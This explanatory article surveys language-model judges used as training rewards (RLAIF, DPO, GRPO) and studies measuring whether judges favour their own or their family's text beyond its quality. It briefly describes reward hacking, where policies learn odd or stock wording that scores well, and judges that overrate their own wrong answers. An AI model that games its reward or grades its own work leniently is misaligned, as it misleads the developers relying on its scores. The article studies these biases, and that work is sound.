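# Language-model judges as reward sources and their pull on the style of the models they train

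## How a language model's verdicts become a training reward

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a vast body of text, then turn it into an assistant through further rounds of training, together called post-training. Much of post-training relies on judgements of which of two answers is better, or how good a single answer is. People used to make most of these judgements, but developers now give a large share of them to language models. A language model that scores or compares texts written by itself or another model is called a judge. Training on a judge's verdicts instead of human ones is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

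If a judge gives higher marks to text that resembles its own, a model trained on those marks may learn to write like the judge. If many developers rely on the same few judges, their models may also start to write alike.

### Policy, reward, penalty, perplexity

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is in effect a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. For example, a policy asked to name a fruit might answer "apple" 40% of the time and "quince" 1% of the time.

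Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. A model trained on ten thousand customer questions, each with a courteous reply from a skilled clerk, becomes more likely to produce replies of that kind. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes its own answers instead. Each answer receives a number called the reward (say 8 for a clear recipe and 3 for a muddled one), and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

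Training on reward alone can push a policy into odd text that happens to score well, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for leaving the reference model, which is the policy as it stood before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

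The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. The number β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for departing from the reference model. If the reference model opens one letter in a thousand with "Dearest" and the trained policy opens every letter that way, the habit adds β times the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9β, to the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the answers.

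A language model can also score text that it did not write. It gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the sum of the natural logarithms of those probabilities is the text's log-probability. Four tokens with a probability of one half each have a log-probability of about −2.8. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability per token. It is 2 for those four tokens and would be 10 if each had a probability of one tenth. For most models, "thank you for your patience" has a low perplexity and "thank you for your trombone" a high one. Text with low perplexity under a given judge is familiar to that judge, meaning that the judge gives its tokens high probabilities on average.

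### From verdict to reward

A judge's verdicts can enter training in three ways. Developers can use them to train a separate reward model, to build a fixed dataset of better and worse answers, or to score each answer right after the policy writes it.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model's verdicts to train an assistant to be harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. The model being trained, called the policy, wrote two answers to each of a large set of prompts meant to provoke harmful ones. A second language model then read the conversation, the two answers as options A and B, and one principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen, such as to choose the response that a wise and polite person would more likely give. The researchers used the probabilities that this judge gave to "A" and "B" as the label, so a 70 to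 30 preference was recorded as 70 to 30 and not as a outright win for one answer. They mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and trained a reward model on the result. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's scores for the policy's answers.

A reward model of this kind learns from comparisons to give each answer a single number, its reward. Under the usual assumption, the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their rewards, and a gap of 2 corresponds to a win about 88 percent of the time. Once the reward model is trained, the judge is no longer needed. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe training a reward model on AI labels as distillation, meaning that one model learns to copy another, in this case the judge's preferences. They also point out that the reward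 model has learned from the early policy's answers and grows stale as the policy changes.

Bai and colleagues found that when they trained the policy too long, it began adding stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to its replies to hostile prompts. The reward, which came partly from AI labels, had evidently made this wording common. This does not show that the wording was the judge's own, because the team did not compare it with what the judge would have written.

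The best-known dataset of AI preferences is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). It contains 63,967 instructions, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of seventeen. OpenAI's GPT-4 read the four answers side by side and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for every score. GPT-4 was also in the pool, so it sometimes scored its own answers alongside those of other models. Cui and colleagues included strong and weak models from the same series so that the same style would appear at several levels of quality and a learner could not simply equate style with quality. This does not correct for any stylistic preferences GPT-4 has as the judge.

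Cui and colleagues used the scores to train a reward model. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, skipped that step. For each instruction they kept the answer with the highest mean score as "chosen" and picked one of the other three at random as "rejected". They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues had introduced a few months before. DPO needs neither a reward model nor fresh answers from the policy. For each pair it computes:

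β × [log(policy ÷ reference, chosen answer) − log(policy ÷ reference, rejected answer)]

For each answer, a ratio compares the probability the policy gives it with the probability the reference model gave it. Training widens the difference between the ratios for the preferred and rejected answers, and the largest updates come from pairs the policy still ranks in the wrong order. A policy trained this way learns the judge's preferences only from a long list of the judge's choices among other models' texts.

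Zephyr scored 7.34 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, against 6.86 for a Llama 2 model ten times its size. GPT-4 grades the answers on MT-Bench, and it had also labelled Zephyr's training data. The benchmark score alone therefore cannot show whether Zephyr was a better assistant or had adapted to GPT-4's preferences, though Zephyr also outscored the other compared models of its size on four multiple-choice tests.

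### One prompt under a live judge

Developers commonly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) when the judge scores new answers during training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to general instructions with language-model judges.

Suppose the prompt asks for a short note to a neighbour whose dog barks at night. The policy writes eight notes. The judge reads each one with the prompt and a set of grading rules, and gives it a whole-number score from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of taking only the most likely one. A judge split evenly between 7 and 8 therefore yields 7.5. Say the eight notes receive 5.0, 5.5, 6.0, 6.0, 6.5, 6.5, 7.0 and 7.5.

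GRPO computes each note's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score, here 6.25, from the note's score and dividing by the standard deviation, here 0.75. The best note gets an advantage of +1.67 and the worst gets −1.67. A note with a respectable score of 6.0 gets −0.33, and training makes it slightly less likely because it scored below the group's mean.

The same advantage applies to every token of a note. Training raises the probability of the winning note's offer to talk things over, and also of the dash in its second line and the "warm regards" at its end. The score does not distinguish the tokens that earned it from the rest. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy, which then goes on to other prompts. Liu and colleagues repeated this cycle for up to 1,200 steps in their experiments. By default, they omitted the penalty for moving away from the reference model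 because they had found that it did not improve results. Without it, no explicit term pulls the policy back toward its old way of writing.

### Why developers use judges

The first reason to use a language model as a judge is that its labels cost less than a human's. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a preference label cost about 6 cents from GPT-4 and 67 cents from a human annotator. The gap has since widened. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026), Lambert puts a human label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and an AI label at under one cent. Judging a whole training run can cost very little. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a reinforcement-learning run of 50 steps, with eight answers to each prompt, in which the judge cost about $12.

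Live scoring also needs more verdicts than people could reasonably supply. Liu and colleagues had around 117,000 training prompts, so scoring eight answers to each would take about 936,000 verdicts in a single pass. At a dollar each, human scores would cost close to a million dollars, and training would have to pause for them at every step. But a judge that reasons before scoring can use as much computing power as the policy. Liu and colleagues gave the policy and the judge four eight-processor machines each.

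Early evidence suggested that cheaper AI labels did not produce worse models than human labels. Lee and colleagues trained one set of policies on human preferences and another on the preferences of Google's PaLM 2, then asked people to compare the results. Evaluators preferred the AI-trained policy's summaries to those of a supervised baseline 71 percent of the time, and the human-trained policy's summaries to the baseline's 73 percent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two policies tied when compared directly. On a test of harmless dialogue, people rated 88 percent of the AI-trained policy's answers harmless, against 76 percent for the human-trained policy.

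Much of the gain in summarization came from length. The baseline's summaries averaged 132 characters, while those of both trained policies averaged more than 160. After a statistical correction for length, the two win rates fell to 59 and 61 percent. Summaries grew by about the same amount with human labels as with AI labels, which is a reason not to attribute every such change in style to the AI judge.

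A program can check the answer to an equation or run a piece of code, but many tasks, such as writing a eulogy, have no answer key. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) lists creative writing and brainstorming among the tasks for which researchers now use judges as the reward in GRPO. The judge often works from a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt, which a language model may itself have written. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. One criterion requires exactly five artifacts, which can be checked by counting, but another asks for informative and engaging language, which depends on the judge's taste.

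Lambert calls RLAIF a default method in post-training, but notes that human data is still used and that companies still regard it as an advantage. As a rule of thumb, he describes human labels as "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels as "low-noise and high-bias". This difference matters a good deal for style. Training averages away many of the mistakes a thousand annotators make, because they err in different directions. A single judge with a fixed taste errs in the same direction every time, and training can't separate that taste from the quality the model is supposed to learn.

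### Style and content

Style here means a text's length, layout, word choice, tone and recurring images. Content is what the text asserts, advises or does. "Boil it for eight minutes" and a cheerful bulleted guide that recommends eight minutes have the same content but very different styles. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

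Real preference data rarely separates accuracy from style. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from a dataset of human feedback on several models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that its information might be out of date and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, which was more current but also longer and more hedged. The label doesn't record why the user preferred it, so a model trained on many such pairs can learn the hedging together with the accuracy.

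### The argument in five links

The claim that judges pull other models toward their own style depends on several steps, any of which can fail. A judge might favour its own text and still not change a policy's style, for example because the penalty prevents the change or because the policy never writes the phrases that the judge would reward. Researchers have studied the first two steps below at length but have rarely measured the third directly.

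1. Judges favour text like their own. They give higher marks to text that they wrote, or that they would have been likely to write.
2. The favour exceeds quality. A strong model's answers are often better, so some of its support for them is deserved, and only the surplus counts as self-preference.
3. Training turns the surplus into a change of style. The policy's answers move toward the judge's writing distribution, that is, the probabilities with which the judge would itself write each possible answer. This movement is the pull toward the judge.
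4. Shared judges make models alike. Policies from different developers, trained on the verdicts of the same few judges, drift toward the same manner of writing.
5. Varied judges reduce this. If several judges have different tastes, combining their verdicts should cancel part of each one's pull, provided that the tastes really do differ.

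## Measuring whether a judge favours its own text beyond its quality

A judge shows self-preference only when it favours its own text more than the text's quality justifies. To measure this, researchers need an independent measure of quality, and none is agreed for open-ended writing. Each team has chosen its own substitute, and the estimates depend heavily on that choice.

### Why win rates mislead

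In an early attempt, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the win rates that several judges gave to six models with those that people gave. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percent higher than people did, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 percent higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some models other than themselves. Because the data were limited and the differences small, the team could not determine whether the judges were biased towards their own answers. A controlled test looked difficult because it would mean rewriting one model's answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

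Some later studies simply counted how often a judge picked its own answer over a rival's. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, show why this fails. They treat a judge's score for an answer as the answer's true quality plus the judge's bias toward it. The chance that the judge picks its own answer is then:

σ(quality gap + bias)

Here σ is the logistic function, which reward models also use to turn a gap in scores into a probability of winning. An unbiased judge whose answer is better by 1 picks its own answer 73 percent of the time, and so does a judge with a bias of 1 whose answer is no better.

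In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4 percent of comparisons, but the panel as a whole ranked Opus first by a wide margin, so most of that preference was deserved. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answer above a competitor's in only 18.8 percent of comparisons, yet it ranked its answers higher than the other judges did. Win rates alone would make Opus look extremely biased and Qwen look unbiased, because they don't account for the quality of the answers.

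### Gold judgments

Chen, Wang and colleagues use a panel of outside models as a stand-in for true quality. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 compare the same two answers as the judge, and their averaged verdict is called the gold judgment. The DBG score (short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is:

judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for those answers

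A positive score indicates self-preference. The team tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 500 prompts from each of three datasets. On AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a 52.3 percent win rate against Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama put Qwen's win rate at 50.0 percent. The gold judges put it at 54.5 percent, so Qwen had undervalued its own answers by about two points and Llama had overvalued its own. Without the gold judges, the gap between the two models' scores would have suggested that Qwen slightly favoured itself.

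The gold judges are also language models. On 100 prompts, they gave the larger of two Llama models a 66 percent win rate, close to the 63 percent human annotators gave it, but the gold judges and humans picked the same winner on only 74 prompts. The subtraction also removes from the score any taste the judge shares with all three gold judges. If they all like bulleted lists, for example, the score would not show it, but a model trained on the judge's verdicts would still earn reward for lists.

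The DBG score also depends on how evenly matched the two models are. Under the team's formula, a bias of 1 adds 23 percentage points to the judge's win rate when the answers are equally good, but only 3 when the judge's own answer is better by 3. A strong judge facing weak rivals can therefore have a small DBG score despite a large bias.

The opposite error affects weak judges, which can get a high DBG score without favouring their own text. If a model's answers deserve to win 5 percent of the time but the model can't tell good answers from bad and picks at random, it will vote for itself half the time and score 45 points. Chen, Wang and colleagues report 41.7 points for the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version, and conclude that larger judges are fairer, but random choices by the smaller model could produce a similar gap.

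### Tasks with checkable answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates deserved from undeserved self-preference by using tasks whose answers a program can check: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice factual questions (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, because many judges favour whichever answer comes first.

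Models that did better on a task also voted for themselves more often, with correlations of roughly 0.8 on all three tasks. Most of these votes were deserved. In pairs where exactly one answer was correct, 96.57 percent of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself on mathematics went to a correct answer, as did 95.16 percent of the 70-billion-parameter Llama's. On the other two tasks, the shares for these models were between 81 and 89 percent.

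Judges did much worse when the mistake was their own. When its own solution was wrong and the rival's was right, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own 86 percent of the time on mathematics and 73 percent on MMLU. Stronger models tended to do this more than weaker ones.

The two findings are compatible because strong models seldom give the wrong answer. Take 100 problems that only one of two models solved, and suppose the judge solved 96 of them. If it picks its own answer on all 96 and on three of the four it got wrong, then its own answer is correct in 97 percent of the cases where it picks it, even though it picks its own answer 75 percent of the time when that answer is wrong.

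The share of deserved votes is only partly reassuring for a judge used as a reward source. Developers use judges mainly for tasks without an answer key, where many of the answers being compared are about equally good. Chen, Wei and colleagues excluded pairs in which both answers were correct and only style or presentation could decide the vote.

### Bias or guesswork

A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution. If it votes for its own wrong answer, it might have done the same for anyone's wrong answer, so the vote alone does not show self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took cases in which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's, replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model, and asked the judge to compare again. They counted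 only the difference between the two votes as self-preference.

They applied this control to data from four earlier studies, including those of both Chen teams, covering 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Qwen2.5-0.5B was guessing. On the AlpacaEval data, it gave 49.8 percent of its vote to its own inferior answers and almost exactly the same share to other models' inferior answers.

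But the average hides large differences between judges:

| Judge and task | Vote share for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, everyday instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points | 1,476 |
| Gemma-2-9B, everyday instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points | 324 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, questions of fact | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
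| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points | 59 |

Some capable judges favour their own text much more than its quality justifies, though several of the estimates rest on a few dozen cases. GPT-4, by contrast, was harsher on its own weak summaries than on those of other models. The paper does not dispute that self-preference exists, but argues that earlier measurements often identified the wrong models as having it.

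Roytburg and colleagues also cast doubt on a proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason step by step before voting. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that this made judges favour their own errors less often. Under the new control the benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen judges showed more self-preference.

### Adjusting for human scores

Where there is no answer key, statistics can do part of the work. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers from nine models to 596 question-answering and summarization prompts. Three trained annotators rated each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and conciseness. The same nine models then rated all the answers, and the team fitted this equation to their scores:

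judge's score = judge's leniency + slope × human score + self-bias (if the text is the judge's own) + family bias (if a relative wrote it)

The full version also allows for differences between the six qualities. In the paper's illustration, the slope is 0.8 and the self-bias is 0.25, so an answer that people rate at 0.5 gets 0.4 from the judge if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did. Without the leniency term, a judge that gives everyone high marks would appear to favour itself.

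GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed positive self-bias, two older Claude models showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own text down, mainly on faithfulness to the source. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, with self-bias of about 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about the same size, so self-bias could change which of them scores higher.

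This method depends on accurate human scores, but agreement among the annotators, corrected for chance, averaged 0.28, where 1 is perfect. If GPT-4o's answers are better in ways that its own scores reflect and the annotators' scores don't, the equation counts the difference as self-bias. The equation also assumes that people and judges have the same other preferences, for example for longer answers. The main results held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for length, and when they replaced the human scores with scores from models outside the family under study.

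### Comparing judges on the same text

Another approach avoids estimating quality by having several judges evaluate the same answer. The answer's quality is the same for all of them, so any disagreement must come from the judges. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this to measure family preference, the extra support a judge gives to text by a model of its own family. The study compared four families of open-weight models (Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5), and no judge evaluated its own answers.

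One judge from each of the four families compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. A win scored 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the team averaged the scores from the two orders. In the resulting four-by-four table, each cell gives one judge's average score for one family.

One way to look for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others in the same row. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other three families an average of 0.460, a difference of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004. By this measure, the Qwen judge is strongly biased towards its own family, while the Yi judge shows almost no bias.

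Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges scored the same family. The other three judges gave Qwen an average of 0.544, 0.076 below the Qwen judge's score. They gave Yi an average of 0.421, also 0.076 below the Yi judge's score. The Yi judge favoured its own family as much as the Qwen judge did, but Yi's weaker answers hid it.

| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Row estimate | Column estimate |
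|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

(Rounding explains small differences in the last digit.)

Each cell is 0.5, plus the candidate family's general strength b, plus a term γ for any particular preference the judge has for that family. With four families, the row estimate is 4/3 × (b + γ) and the column estimate is 4/3 × γ, which doesn't depend on strength. The row estimates gave almost the same information as candidate strength, with a correlation of 0.95, while the column estimates had a correlation with strength of −0.24.

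Across all four families, judges gave their relatives an average support of 0.551 and other families 0.483, a lift of 6.7 percentage points. Part of that gap arises because judges divide a fixed amount of support in each comparison, so favouring relatives means giving other families less. The lift is closer to 5 points when measured against a neutral judge, which would give an average of 0.5.

Even with the text held fixed, a judge might favour answers from its own model family because it correctly identifies merits that other judges miss. To test this, Awuni and colleagues had researchers label 400 pairs without knowing which models wrote them. The team excluded one of the three annotators under criteria fixed in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 had matching verdicts from all four judges. If the own-family judges were more accurate, controlling for the human labels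 should have shrunk the family effect, but its coefficient in the statistical model barely changed, from 0.370 to 0.382.

That evidence is useful but fairly weak. The annotators' agreement was only 0.48 on kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labels that noisy can't control for every real difference in quality. The pairs on which two people agree are also probably the easier ones, so the check mostly leaves out close calls, where a judge's own preferences can most affect its choice.

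The lift was nearly the same, at 6.6 points, when the team repeated the experiment with smaller judges running at higher numerical precision. It fell to 3.7 points when they dropped the Qwen judge. The lift may also be diluted, because the team scored a case as a tie if the judge's verdict changed when the answers swapped places, which happened 55.4 percent of the time. Among the remaining pairs the lift was 21.1 points, but these are a selected group in which some judges appear far more often than others.

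Awuni and colleagues also measured how familiar each text was to the judge. Judges gave the tokens in answers from their own model family a typical probability of about one half, against one quarter for other families' answers (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When the team added this difference to their statistical model, the coefficient for family fell by 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116. Familiarity may therefore explain much of the effect, but the 61 percent can't be read as the share that familiarity causes. Coefficients in this kind of model can shift whenever a variable is added, and something else could make a text both easier to predict and more appealing. The team measured familiarity on only the first 400 characters of each answer.

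### How widespread it is

The newer models in the medical study show the same pattern more strongly. Ansari and colleagues also compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that same answer. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average. Against seven rivals, moving up 1.22 positions raises an answer's win rate by about 17 percentage points. The effect ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and was about as large when the judges had no grading criteria. Physicians have not yet finished reviewing the answers, so some of this preference may turn out to be deserved.

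The measured bias can also depend on whether the judge ranks or scores answers. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. It may score all answers strictly, but its own less strictly than the rest. A developer who looked only at its scores would conclude that it was biased against its own answers.

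Not every study finds that judges favour themselves. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as equally good. For each of 20 judges, they measured how often it chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. Eight judges favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no clear preference. The differences ranged from +0.307 for Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

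The baseline in this design corrects for judges that rarely give a firm verdict, but not for a general preference that a judge's own writing happens to satisfy. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would be scored as self-preferring. That is a flaw when studying self-preference itself, but it hardly matters when training a model, since the policy would earn the same reward for length either way.

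Self-preference also appears in other kinds of judging. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 multimodal models write and score image captions. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and each writer's quality, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions. Rubrics, which developers often use for rewards, do not reliably solve the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that one small Gemma judge overrated itself by nearly 11 points on a set of health questions graded by rubric, while the Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves.

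Many judges favour their own text, including several of the strongest current ones, but the size and even the direction of the effect vary by model and by method. These results therefore make it hard to claim that judges in general favour their own text, and a developer who wants to know whether a particular judge does has to test it.

### From a leaderboard to a reward

A lift of 3 to 8 points is large for ranking models. Awuni and colleagues compared their 6.7-point lift with the gaps between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval top ten. The typical gap was 1.09 points, and only one of the nine was larger than the lift. The lift and the gaps are different quantities, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale, but it suggests that the choice of judge could easily reorder closely matched models.

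The effect on any one verdict in training is slight. Suppose a judge compares two equally good answers and picks the one closer to its own style 55 percent of the time, about the rate at which judges favoured their relatives. Over 20 pairs that means 11 votes to 9, which nobody would notice. Over 10,000 pairs it means 5,500 to 4,500, a margin of 1,000. A judge with no preference would produce a margin of more than 200 only about one time in twenty.

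Roytburg and colleagues found that a judge's votes for its own answers can be random guesses. These guesses inflate some measures of bias but largely cancel out in training, as human annotators' random errors do.

A reward model trained on those 10,000 votes would give the judge-like style a bonus of about 0.2. That bonus rarely changes which answer wins when one is clearly better. If one answer is better by 2, the bonus raises its chance of winning from 88 to 90 percent. The bonus matters most when two answers are about equally good, and ties may become more common as training improves the policy's weaker answers.

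None of these studies trained a model on the verdicts it measured, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect than 55 to 45 in practice. The lifts come from comparing different models, whose writing can differ a lot, whereas in GRPO the judge scores several answers from one policy, which tend to be similar. GRPO also subtracts the group's average score, so a bonus that all the answers share has no effect, and the judge's taste can steer training only where some answers are closer to its own writing than others.

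## Why a judge might favour text like its own

The styles a judge rewards depend on why it favours text like its own. If it gives extra marks only to text it identifies as its own, a policy has to imitate that particular judge to earn them. If it gives them to any prose it can easily predict, a policy might do just as well by writing like a typical chatbot.

Researchers have proposed four explanations. They are compatible, and more than one may hold for the same judge.

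| Explanation | What the judge responds to | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Signs that it wrote the text | Disguising the author should remove the preference |
| Familiarity | How predictable the text is to it | Predictable text should score well whoever wrote it |
| Functional similarity | Answers that match its own, including wrong ones | Judges should overrate models that make the same mistakes |
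| Inherited values | Ideas that its base model already favoured | Judges built on different base models should disagree even after identical training |

A base model is a language model before post-training.

### Self-recognition

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. Recognition here means only that a model picks out its own text more often than chance, which does not imply any concept of itself. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, which also included human-written summaries. Each model then compared its own summaries with others. In one prompt it chose the better summary, and in another it tried to identify the one it had written.

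GPT-4 picked out its own summary from a pair 73.5 percent of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the GPT models. Recognition was much harder when a model had only one summary to judge. GPT-4 nearly always answered "no" when asked if it had written the summary, even when it had.

The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using half of the articles for training and half for testing. Accuracy rose above 90 percent, and self-preference also rose. The relation between the two was nearly linear across the fine-tuned versions, including when the team trained on one collection and tested on the other.

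Something other than recognition may have caused the preference to rise. Panickssery and colleagues checked that fine-tuning had not simply improved the models' summaries. They also fine-tuned copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these copies' recognition and preference scores followed the same linear trend. The link therefore doesn't depend on training for recognition, but the two scores could still have a common cause. For example, fine-tuning for recognition made the models more decisive, and a more decisive model could get more extreme scores on both measures. The team presents its results as evidence of a causal link, not proof. It had no independent measure of which summaries were better.

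Labelling a text with its author can change a judge's verdict. When Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summaries wrongly labelled as theirs, but only in one of the two collections. Llama 2 showed no clear effect.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested how authorship labels affect the scores given by ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To keep writing style out of the test, they had each model choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and the judges scored these selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, the judges did not favour their own selections overall, after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges and excluding two judges that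 hardly distinguished between selections. The researchers then labelled equally good selections as either the judge's own or another model's. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points, whether or not it was true.

A judge that scores a policy's answers usually sees no such label, so it would have to infer the author from the text. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested how much this matters by slightly disguising the text. Five judges compared their own answers to reading-comprehension questions with those of other models, and the study focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Replacing two words of the judge's explanation with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise its answer and to prefer it. The same edits had much less effect when the judge compared two other models' answers. In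 a check of 500 examples, people found the edited versions as good as the originals.

Mahbub and Feng's synonym swaps are the nearest thing to a causal test of self-recognition, but they don't rule out familiarity, because swapping in a synonym also makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it. Some programs for detecting AI-written text rely on this effect, which is where Mahbub and Feng got the idea for their edits.

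*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* also suggests that judges are more lenient towards text they recognise as their own. Nine open-weight judges decided whether programs had passed a set of tests whose true results were known. When a judge recognised a program as its own, it wrongly marked failed tests as passed 1.88 times as often as it did for unrelated models' programs. When it didn't recognise its own program, it did so 0.72 times as often. However, the judges may have been more likely to identify programs as their own if the code looked correct to them, which would explain both the recognition and the lenient marking.

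### Familiarity

A judge can favour its own text without identifying the author. Models generally find their own text easy to predict, so a judge that rewards predictable text will favour itself as a side effect. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on a dataset of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. They first measured self-preference as:

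agreement with people when people preferred the judge's answer − agreement with people when people preferred the rival's answer

GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight judges, 0.520. It agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5 percent when they preferred the other answer.

A strong model could get a score like this without any bias. If GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 comparisons, and people pick the better answer 90 percent of the time, they will rightly prefer the rival's answer 9 times and wrongly prefer it 9 times. A perfect judge would agree with half of those 18 votes and nearly all of the votes for GPT-4, so it would score 0.49. The actual data look similar, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88 percent of the comparisons behind its score.

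The study's evidence on familiarity doesn't depend on this score. Wataoka and colleagues measured how much more predictable one answer was than the other to the judge, and compared how often the judge and people chose it. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and so did several Llama models in a follow-up test. The effect was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, except for Dolly and StableLM, both among the weaker models. If self-recognition were the main cause, the judges should have treated their own answers differently from equally predictable answers by other models.

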